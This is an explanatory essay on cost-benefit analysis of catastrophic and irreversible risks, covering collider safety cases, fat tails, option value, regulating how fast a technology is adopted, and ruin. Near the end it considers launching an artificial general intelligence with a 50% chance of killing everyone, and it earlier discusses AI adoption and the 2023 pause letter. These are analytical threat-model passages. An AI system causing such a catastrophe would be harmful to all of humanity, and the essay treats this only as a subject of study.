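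In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. It relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. They corrected the analysis and got a risk below one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues then looked at the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, where the main worry was that collisions might create a black hole. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, the last term of the formula had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for that much confidence and called for further study before anyone relied on the safety report alone. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who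 helped write the report, has spoken of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no one can be that sure of a physical argument.

However, the 0.15% limit is less demanding than it sounds. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the earlier one, the estimated risk went down. The CERN report also gave three arguments for safety. The first was that a tiny black hole would evaporate. The second was that a stable one could be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge, which it probably couldn't do. The third was that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in one of these arguments doesn't invalidate the others. The combined case may well meet the limit, but someone has to estimate how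 likely all three are to fail together.

### Fat tails and unlimited losses

The formula for model error corrects a single probability. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) studied a range of possible losses and found that uncertainty about the worst of them could dominate a cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. If they knew the width, the probability of an outcome would fall very fast as the outcome got more extreme. But the true curve might be wider than the estimate, and allowing for that makes extreme outcomes more likely. The result is a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which the probability of a disaster shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the disaster gets bigger. More data make the tail thinner, but it stays fat however much they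 collect, because rare events hardly ever appear in the data.

The other ingredient is risk aversion. With a utility of −1 divided by consumption, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. If each further halving is an eighth as likely as the one before, it adds half as much to the expected value of an extra unit, so the total is finite. But if each is a quarter as likely, it adds as much as the one before, and the total is infinite. Weitzman proved that his kind of uncertainty also produces an infinite total, which he called the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people should give up any amount of consumption today to guarantee one more unit in the future.

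To get finite answers, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption. He derived it from a number λ, which measures how much consumption a society would trade for a small reduction in the risk of its own destruction. With the utility function above, the share of its consumption that the society would pay to remove a probability *q* of destruction is

λ*q* / (1 + λ*q*)

For an individual's own death, λ is around 100, since the value of a statistical life is very roughly a hundred times yearly consumption. No one can measure λ for a civilisation, yet the amount a society should pay for safety depends mostly on it. To remove a 0.5% chance of destruction, a society would pay 33% of its consumption if λ is 100, 83% if it is 1,000 (Weitzman's own example), and 98% if it is 10,000.

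Weitzman thought climate change might be such a case. He guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20 °C, and he called these figures "wildly uncertain". They now look high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5 °C of warming, although that range leaves out some slow effects that Weitzman included, such as methane from thawing soils.

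The climate economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he criticized the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's kind of utility function, with no minimum, implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

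Nordhaus also doubted that the tails are fat enough. He argued that ice-core records rule out warming of more than about 12 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. He also found that severe falls in output were common across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, but the worst ones were rare enough that the theorem would apply only with a risk aversion of at least 4, whereas Weitzman's examples use 2. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a policy would work. Even an infinite expected loss from asteroids would be no reason to buy a defence that can't stop the largest ones.

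Weitzman had already answered the earlier critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He said he cared more about the basic idea than the mathematics, and noted that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in his climate model. If the extreme results of those functions are unbelievable, Nordhaus's conclusions also depend on an arbitrary choice. Nordhaus's model also estimated the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming, and other curves that fit equally well can give far larger losses.

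Nordhaus is right that nobody should act on an infinite expected loss. His evidence about the tails is weaker, because a world in collapse couldn't get goods and aid from abroad the way a country in a slump can. Weitzman is still right that an analyst who leaves out the worst cases should have to show that including them would not change the answer.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If analysts must count remote catastrophes, it may seem that anyone can justify any expense by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Suppose a $1 billion measure would prevent a harm that someone values at 10<sup>21</sup> dollars. The measure breaks even if the probability of that harm is one in a trillion, but is worth only $1 million if the probability is one in a quadrillion, and nobody can tell which is right for a speculative danger. A campaigner can also make the measure look worthwhile by claiming that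 the harm would be larger, without showing that it is more likely. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger threatens a harm so vast that maximizing expected value would mean handing over your wallet.

An official who ignored every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, would ignore a thousand separate hazards with a chance of one in two million each, even though their combined chance is about 1 in 2,000. Weitzman also objects that such thresholds are arbitrary. Nordhaus suggests putting a limit on how bad an outcome can be, which keeps the expected loss finite, but remote dangers can still dominate the decision if the limit is very high.

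Ord and colleagues give a better answer in their reply to the objection that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. No one can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but since there is no plausible way for it to do so, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, and the two possibilities cancel out. A remote danger should affect a decision only if there is some reason to think that one choice makes it more likely than another. The same test applies to the safety measure, because a $1 billion programme could also have remote and terrible consequences.

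A small probability can still be well founded. If craters and tracked orbits show that an asteroid of a certain size strikes once in a hundred million years, the chance of one in the next two centuries is about 1 in 500,000. An official can multiply that number by the harm with some confidence, because it rests on evidence of a kind that Pascal's mugger doesn't have.

### What helps in practice

Decision science has no agreed method for dealing with uncertain catastrophes, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). But as with the factory's valves, officials often need only a probability range that lies entirely above or below the break-even point, not an exact figure. For the measure in the first table, more research is useful only if it could move the estimate across the 10% break-even point.

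Ranges can also test the worst cases. Nordhaus imagines officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They start with earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year and arrive at 100 metres. Then they repeat the analysis with rarer and larger earthquakes. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the extremes hardly matter. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the answer depends on how rare an earthquake they consider, and they should say so when they publish it.

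If the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, it may be better to study the danger before deciding. Suppose the best guess is a 12% chance that the danger is real. Adopting the measure costs 10 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 12, so without more information one should adopt it. If a study could show for certain whether the danger is real, officials would pay the 10 only when it is, for an expected cost of 1.2. That is 8.8 less than the cost of adopting the measure now, so the study would be worth up to 8.8.

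Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one would detect a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, acting on its result would have an expected loss of 4.24, with 1.84 from the cost of the measure and 2.4 from missed dangers. The study is still worth up to 5.76. Its accuracy depends partly on how officials set it up. Ord and colleagues recommend having separate groups repeat the calculations, looking for independent arguments that reach the same answer, and having a "red team" argue that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether the method correctly predicts smaller accidents, which happen often enough for their frequency to be measured.

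The figure of 5.76 holds only if the danger does not strike during the study. If the study is free, waiting for it is better than adopting the measure at once, unless the danger, if real, has more than about a two-thirds chance of striking before the results come in. If the study costs 3, that threshold falls to about one third. If officials can get back most of the measure's cost, they can sometimes avoid the choice by adopting it now and dropping it if the study finds no danger.

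## How much is it worth to avoid a step that cannot be undone?

Nobody can bring back an ancient forest after cutting it down, so it may be worth waiting to learn more before deciding. Putting off an irreversible step lets people use what they learn later, and economists call the value of being able to do so "quasi-option value."

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974, and so did Claude Henry. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities could keep for visitors or open to loggers. If they keep it, they can still log it later if the timber turns out to be worth more, but they can't undo the logging if they find that the forest was worth more.

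The argument requires uncertainty about costs or benefits, some prospect of learning more, and at least one irreversible option. It doesn't require risk aversion, since *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) derives the result for a planner who maximizes expected benefits.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology yields 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 20% chance that it is unsafe, in which case it still yields 10 in the first period but causes a loss of 80 in the second. Deployment cannot be undone. By the start of the second period, researchers will know whether the technology is safe, even if nobody has deployed it.

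Deploying now gains 10 at first and then loses 8 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −8). The total is 2, so an analyst who compares deploying now only with never deploying will approve it. Waiting gives up the first 10, but people then deploy the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 8 on average (0.8 × 10).

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
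| Deploy now | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deploy now and withdraw if unsafe | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The last row is possible only if people can withdraw the technology before it does any damage. That ability raises the value of the best choice from 8 to 18, so a reliable off switch would be worth up to 10. Even an unreliable switch makes deploying now better than waiting if it has more than a 37.5% chance of working.

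Without a switch, waiting is a safety measure like any other. People give up the 10 they would have gained in the first period, and waiting prevents an expected harm of 16, which is 20% of 80. Waiting therefore stops being the best choice once the first-period benefit exceeds 16.

Waiting breaks even when the probability of danger is 10/80, or 12.5%. If people learned nothing by waiting, their only alternative to deploying now would be to give up the technology, which would be right only if the probability of danger were above about 22%. Between 12.5% and 22%, waiting is better than deploying now only because people will know more later.

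Fisher and Hanemann give rough numbers for a partly real case. In 1977 a search of a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and is immune to several corn viruses. Developing the area earlier would have wiped it out. Fisher and Hanemann imagine a planner who doesn't yet know what is there and expects future benefits of $763 million from preserving the land and $3.1 billion from developing it. There is a small chance that preserving it will bring in up to $6.8 billion. They calculate a quasi-option value of $328 million. Although the expected future benefits strongly favour development, she should wait unless developing the land at once would bring at least $328 million more in the current period than preserving it.

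### Two kinds of option value

Investors use a related concept, often under the same name, that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in 1994. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference. The Arrow-Fisher-Henry value is how much learning adds for someone who waits. In the example it is 8, because if she waited and learned nothing, she would not deploy in the second period either and would end up with nothing. The Dixit-Pindyck value is how much the chance to wait and learn adds to the best now-or-never choice. That choice is worth 2, so the value is 8 − 2 = 6.

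The two values can differ a lot. If the first-period benefit were 17, deploying now would be worth 9, which beats waiting. News would still be worth 8 to anyone who waited, so the Arrow-Fisher-Henry value would stay at 8, but the Dixit-Pindyck value would fall to zero. An analyst should compare the 8 with the net value of deploying now, whereas a Dixit-Pindyck value above zero means that waiting is better. The name an analyst uses doesn't reliably show which value they calculated. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, ends up using that name for the equivalent of the 6, the Dixit-Pindyck value.

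There are few real estimates of either. Bulte and colleagues (2002), cited by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect when they asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The compensation people implicitly wanted for committing at once, instead of spending another year learning about the benefits, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. With so few studies, officials largely have to work out each case separately.

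### When waiting teaches too little

Waiting is worth 8 in the example only because we are certain to learn the truth in time. If there is only some chance of learning it, the value of waiting shrinks in proportion, and below a 25% chance, waiting is worth less than the 2 from deploying now. According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann explicitly assume that people can learn without acting, which is reasonable for their corn example, because botanists can study a wild plant without ploughing up its habitat. The assumption is less reasonable for a technology whose effects depend on how millions of people use it. Gans (2024) studies the best pace for adopting artificial intelligence when its harms are uncertain. Some effects, such as whether it will replace workers, are hard to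 judge before businesses use it, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports his conclusion that slowing down makes no sense in such cases. He qualifies this for a rollout that nobody can reverse, because what people learn then comes too late to be of much use.

A small trial can often avoid this problem. Suppose that deploying the technology at a tenth of full scale would reveal whether it is safe, and that both the benefit and the harm are a tenth as large. The trial yields 1 in the first period. In the second, people expand to full scale if the technology is safe and suffer a loss of 8 if it isn't. The expected total is 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8, or 7.4, nearly as good as learning without any deployment. But if even a small trial could cause the full loss of 80, as an escaped virus might, the trial would be worth −7, and doing nothing would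 be better. Trials are therefore a good way to resolve uncertainty about side effects that grow with use, but not about dangers where a single escape could cause the full harm.

### When the choice is a matter of degree

In the redwood example, the authorities either log the forest or don't. But many decisions are about how much to do, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit this decade. For these, the prospect of learning more later can be a reason to do either more or less now.

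In 1980, Larry Epstein found a general condition for how expecting better information should change what people do today. It depends on how much an extra unit of activity today would add to the value of the future, given each belief people might later hold about the danger. If this marginal value is a concave function of the later belief (its graph bends downwards), people who expect better information should do less today, and if it is convex, they should do more. This is because better information moves later beliefs closer to certainty one way or the other, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers the function's average value.

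In one of Epstein's own examples, someone saves money now and decides next year how much more to save. If she strongly prefers steady consumption, she saves less now when she will learn the return on further savings before next year's decision. Better information will make her later years better on average, and she spends some of that gain in advance. This result is counterintuitive because saving keeps her options open, which seems more useful when she expects to learn more.

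Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the same mathematics supports the precautionary principle. In their model people use a substance that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up over two periods. Between the periods scientists learn something about the toxicity. This has opposing effects on how much people should use at first:

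- They will be able to respond better later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now.
- They will also respond more strongly to whatever the scientists find, so their future is more variable, and cautious people prepare for that by using less now.

Expecting better science makes people more cautious now if their "prudence" is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence here measures how much more someone saves when the future becomes riskier. For the most common family of utility functions, the condition is that relative risk aversion is below 1. The household in the first section, whose utility is −1 divided by its wealth, has a relative risk aversion of 2, so expecting better science would make it use more of the substance now, at least if it could clean up later. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, so economists can't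 say in general whether expecting better science makes people more or less cautious.

Irreversibility is another reason for caution, because people who have used too much may be unable to remove what has built up. In simulations by Gollier and colleagues with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of the most informative research cut first-period use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove the buildup. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the prospect of better research sometimes lowered use and sometimes raised it.

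Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have exaggerated the exceptions. They argue that failing the condition doesn't prove that precaution is wrong in a given case, and they use simulations of the savings problem to trace the exception to a strong wish for steady consumption rather than to risk aversion. They consider this a special case, but it isn't obviously rare, because many people do want steady consumption. The 1974 result still holds for a yes-or-no decision about a forest. But an official setting an emissions limit can't assume, without working it out, that expecting to know more in ten years favours a stricter or a laxer limit.

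### When the precaution is irreversible too

In the worked example, people can end the precaution whenever they like and lose only the benefits they have missed. Many precautions are harder to abandon. A power company that installs expensive filters can't resell them for what it paid if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Quasi-option value is then a reason to delay the filters as well as the pollution.

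Climate policy risks irreversible losses whether or not emissions are cut. The American judge Richard Posner argued that modest emission cuts now would buy an option to slow warming later at a lower cost. Others have answered that money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, so uncertainty is a reason to spend less. Sunstein agrees that both kinds of loss are irreversible and says the decision depends on how large and how likely they are. He concludes that the losses from climate change are big enough to justify the investment. The difference in duration supports him, since a badly chosen power station wears out in a few decades while some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries.

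Institutions can also make a precaution permanent. A government that bans a technology until scientists have studied it creates an agency to enforce the ban, and perhaps companies that profit from it. The ban might then stay in place even after the technology has proved safe. In the worked example, waiting is still better than deploying now unless the chance of this is above 75%. But if the first-period benefit is 14 instead of 10, deploying now is worth 6, and the threshold falls to 25%. A time limit on the ban would therefore be valuable, provided that legislators don't renew it out of habit.

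If the technology is a medicine, some patients who need it in the first period will die before the second. Their deaths are as irreversible as any harm the medicine might do, but they don't prevent anyone from approving it later, so they don't affect what the later choice is worth. They count as part of the first-period benefit that delay gives up. If they add 7 to the original benefit of 10, the total of 17 exceeds the limit of 16, and the medicine should be released now despite the 20% chance of disaster.

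### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable loss

Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. Permanence alone doesn't justify spending much to prevent a loss, since losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent. He thinks people who worry about irreversible damage to the environment mean one of two things.

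One is lost flexibility, as with the redwoods. Sunstein proposes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle" for such cases. When regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible loss is, they should be willing to pay a premium to keep their options open until they know more. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, which he rejects, this one limits how much they should pay. The premium depends on what they expect to learn and what the delay costs, and it can be zero.

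The other is the loss of something irreplaceable. When people mourn an extinct species of tiger, they mean that nothing else, including money, is the same kind of thing, not just that deciding later would have been useful. Sunstein asks officials to recognise what kind of loss it is when they decide, but he doesn't think this makes the tiger infinitely valuable, and he doesn't derive any particular premium from it.

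Officials need to keep the two apart because either can occur alone. Money spent on an advertising campaign is gone for good, but one pound is as good as another. If the last few animals of a species are too old to breed, the loss will be irreplaceable, but delay can't preserve an option that no longer exists. In the worked example, a graver loss makes deploying now look worse without making the news more valuable to someone who waits. If the loss were 200 instead of 80, deploying now would be worth −22, but waiting would still be worth 8. (Human extinction would be a loss of both kinds, and the next section considers what is special about having no backup.)

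### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

With more than two periods, the question becomes how quickly to expand. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not cause a disaster. If it does, sectors using the technology suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some of them can't switch back.

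Each quiet year makes people a little more confident that no disaster is coming. A sector should switch when

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (present value of the loss from being stuck)

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes if the technology is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As *μ* falls, the condition holds for more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The best path usually starts slowly and speeds up later.

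In their illustration, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors would then be unable to give up the technology, and yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

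Acemoglu and Lensman explain why a more powerful technology should spread more slowly in the later stages of adoption. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and when growth is close to the discount rate, most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses little. Their formula implies that the first sectors should still switch sooner with the more powerful technology, after about 9 years instead of 18.

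These long delays depend heavily on how soon a danger would become apparent, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. If a disaster took 4 years on average to appear instead of 20, the same formula would allow full adoption after about 18 years at the lower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology, but acknowledge that early trials in a few sectors could be worthwhile if people learn from using it.

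In this model, private firms will adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are profitable. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but regulators would need to know a great deal about the damage in each. More crudely, regulators could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

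*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by doing. It recommends an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a firm may have scaled up a technology by a given date. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control, sets the cap accordingly, and revises it as evidence comes in. Firms pay no tax below the cap. In the two-period example, the cap might be a tenth of full scale at first and rise to full scale only if the trial goes well.

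A firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, even so, society does at least as well under the cap as it would if the regulator ran the technology with its own information. The intuition is that a firm more willing than society to take risks will hold back only if it has bad news or expects news worth waiting for, and then holding back is good for society too. No other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case. They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A slower pace can also allow time to make the technology safer, and the same kind of cap is still best when they add this to the model.

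The guarantee depends on how well the regulator judges the danger. A regulator who badly underestimates it will set the cap too high, and one who overestimates it will hold back a safe technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They do comment on one attempt to impose a limit, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. With hindsight they think it was premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot. What people learned is a fair point in favour of having gone ahead, but the lack of harm is weaker evidence, because a gamble can turn out well and still have been a mistake. In the two-period example, deploying at once turns out well four times in five, but waiting is still the better choice.

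## What changes when there is no backup?

When a factory burns down, an insurer pays for a new one, and engineers study the wreck to make the next factory safer. This works because other people and factories survive the fire. A backup is a separate copy or group that would survive the loss of the first and could replace it. A manuscript that exists in a single copy has no backup, and neither does humanity. Losing the only copy is irreversible, as felling the redwoods would be. It also defeats three ordinary ways of coping with risk: insurance, averaging over many cases, and learning from failure.

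### Insurance and averages

Insurance moves money from people who were lucky to people who weren't. If ten thousand factories each have a 3% chance of an accident each year, about 300 owners will claim in a given year and 9,700 will pay premiums without claiming. No insurer could pay if all ten thousand burned at once, and if a disaster killed everybody, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Owners also learn about risk from the price of insurance. If an insurer doubles a factory's premium, the owner learns that someone with money at stake thinks the factory is dangerous. Nobody sells insurance against a disaster that would kill everybody, so people don't get that kind of warning about it.

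Chong studies what people can do when they can't buy insurance. They can still make a loss less likely (self-protection) or smaller (self-insurance). Backing up the data on a computer network, for example, is self-insurance. Until humanity has some equivalent of a backup, it has to rely mostly on self-protection.

Without a backup, the average outcome is also a poorer guide to what will happen. An insurer's yearly bill is close to the expected harm, but the owner of a single copy either keeps it or loses it entirely. That alone is no reason to abandon expected value, because a person makes thousands of one-off choices in a lifetime, and good and bad luck tend to even out unless one loss rules out any further choices.

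Suppose a player starts with £100 and keeps staking all of it on a bet with a 90% chance of a 20% gain and a 10% chance of losing everything. Each round raises expected wealth by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so expected wealth after 50 rounds is about £4,690. But the chance of not going broke in 50 rounds is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If 1,000 people play, about five will end up with about £910,000 each and the rest will have nothing.

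If the thousand players shared their money equally after every round, each would finish with about £4,690, so the bet is excellent for a group that pools its money. A lone player can do reasonably well by holding some money back. Under the Kelly criterion, staking 40% each time makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. A typical player who does this has about £248 after 50 rounds and is never wiped out, because the 60% held back works as a backup. Humanity can't stake 40% of itself on a dangerous technology unless the other 60% would be safe if the technology went wrong.

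### How small risks add up

If the chance of losing the only copy is *p* each year, the chance of losing it within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A risk of 0.1% a year therefore gives about a 63% chance of loss within 1,000 years.

| Yearly risk | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
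| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) cites an analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year, and concludes that such a war is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. At 1% a year, the chance reaches 95% after about 300 years, but at 0.1% that takes about 3,000. A nuclear war might well leave survivors, but the same arithmetic applies to dangers that would leave none.

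The total doesn't approach 100% if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the chance that the loss ever happens is only about 13%. Lasting reductions are therefore worth far more than temporary ones. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the average time until the loss is about 1,000 years. Removing the risk for one year adds one year to that average, while halving it permanently adds 1,000.

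### Learning from failure

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), attacking the demand that engineers prove a technology safe before anyone uses it. First models are rarely reliable, and their users find the faults that engineers correct in later models. With fewer trials, more faults stay hidden. He doubted that the steam engine would have met that demand.

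He also thought that trying to anticipate every danger makes people less able to cope with the ones they miss. Far more harms are possible than have ever happened, so guarding against all of them uses up the money and skill needed to recover from a surprise. He preferred "resilience", the ability to overcome problems after they occur. For energy policy, that meant keeping several sources so that no single failure could be crippling.

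All of this assumes that someone survives. Wildavsky wrote that a second generation cannot learn from the first if there isn't one, meaning that a ban on early reactors would prevent anyone from building better ones. The remark also applies to an early technology that kills everybody. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom writes that with existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's potential, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before one has ever occurred.

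Wildavsky partly accepted this. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) say that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Later, in *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better. The two sides mostly disagree about how many dangers are unrecoverable. If there are only a few, people can anticipate those and leave everything else to trial and error.

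Anticipation often has to rely on theory. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They could not run a trial without risking the planet, so they relied on calculations, judged the chance exceptionally small, and tested the bomb in July 1945. According to Baum, they still described further work as "highly desirable" in their report, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. The test did not ignite the atmosphere, but that result could not show whether they had been careful enough.

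### Does ruin fall outside cost-benefit analysis?

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to this kind of loss. They call it "ruin", a loss after which the decision-maker can't continue, so no later gain can repair it.

One argument is that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one. After about 7,000 such risks, the total chance of ruin reaches 50%, and it keeps rising towards certainty as more are taken. Proponents of this argument therefore want people to treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

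The other argument is about the size of the harm. They measure a harm by how much it destroys and for how long. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Society should not take an action unless scientists are nearly certain that it could not cause ruin.

Taleb and colleagues apply this rule more narrowly than the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle. It covers only harms that could spread through a whole system and whose worst cases outweigh everything else. It doesn't forbid crossing the road, because the harm from misjudging traffic doesn't spread that way. It allows nuclear power on a small scale, because an accident would be local. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and which farmers grow over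 huge areas. They are right that a mistake with these crops could spread, but it could do so without causing ruin. A fault in modified maize could reach every continent and still leave people with wheat and rice.

Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle applies to this rule too, because every option may carry some risk of ruin. If two options both have an infinite expected harm, the rule can't rank them. Supporters of modified crops say that the crops prevent famine, and Taleb and colleagues reply that this is like urging someone to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, since hunger has other causes and simpler remedies. That reply is fair for famine, which is a local harm, but it doesn't help with an asteroid on course for the Earth, where doing nothing could be ruinous and a powerful new rocket might be dangerous too. Taleb and colleagues also say it is usually wiser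 to remove a dangerous activity than to add a new intervention, but stopping an asteroid requires an intervention.

They also say that some risks are so small that people can treat them as zero. Nature has survived trillions of small disturbances, so scratching your nose won't end life on Earth. They add that an increase in the probability of ruin from 10<sup>−40</sup> to 10<sup>−30</sup> is not very worrying. I agree, but if the harm were infinite, both probabilities would give an infinite expected harm, so dismissing them only makes sense if the harm is finite.

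Governments face the same problem when they set budgets. The Fabius Maximus blog post *Nassim Nicholas Taleb looks at the risks threatening humanity* (2016) points out that nobody can spend vast sums on every possible catastrophe, from nuclear war to a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field. "At all costs" does not rank the risks, so officials still have to compare probabilities and costs.

A defender could revise the rule to always choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin. That ranks the options, but it would require people to give up almost everything they value to cut the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Hardly anyone goes this far to avoid their own death, which is ruin for them. Taleb and colleagues answer that individuals must die anyway, but a society should be as close to immortal as possible.

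However, even a very long future is finite, which is hard to deny if you accept the repetition argument. If a yearly risk of 0.1% from other causes would eventually end humanity, then ruin today would deprive humanity of about 1,000 years on average. The loss could be infinite only if the other risks shrank fast enough to leave humanity a real chance of lasting forever, and then small risks would not always add up to certainty.

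If losing humanity would be a finite loss, there is a limit to what people should pay to make it less likely. If that loss is as bad as losing 1,000 years of world output, removing a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth about nine hours of output. If it is as bad as losing a million years of output, the same reduction is worth a year's output. Much of the difference between these limits depends on the value of future generations, which a later section discusses.

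Repetition still matters despite both objections. An official who approves a small chance of ruin should ask how many similar risks others have approved and will approve. To keep the total chance of ruin over 1,000 years below 1%, society could accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 a year from all sources combined. A project with a 1-in-10,000 risk would use up ten years of that allowance, which its promoters might not notice if they considered only their own project.

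### When refusing the risk is also dangerous

Baum calls the choice between a risky technology and life without it the "great downside dilemma". Few people with comfortable lives would play Russian roulette for a million dollars, but someone dying of a disease who could not afford the cure might consider it. Civilisation could be in a similar position if a technology might destroy it but might also remove other threats to its survival.

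He asks whether to launch an artificial general intelligence (an AI capable across a wide range of fields) if it has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it. If these are the only options and survival is all that matters, launching is better. A rule against any action that could cause ruin would forbid the launch and leave humanity worse off.

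But the two risks come at different times. Suppose the 60% is spread evenly over a century, at about 0.9% a year, and that the technology would end the other threats if it worked. Waiting ten years would then carry a 9% chance of dying out in the meantime. If researchers used those ten years to cut the technology's risk from 50% to 40%, waiting would be the best choice.

| Choice | Chance that humanity survives the century |
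|---|---|
| Never launch | 40% |
| Launch now | 50% |
| Wait ten years, then launch at a 40% risk | 55% |

Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the technology's risk below about 45%. It also spares people now alive an immediate 50% chance of death, whereas many of them would live out their lives before the other threats occurred.

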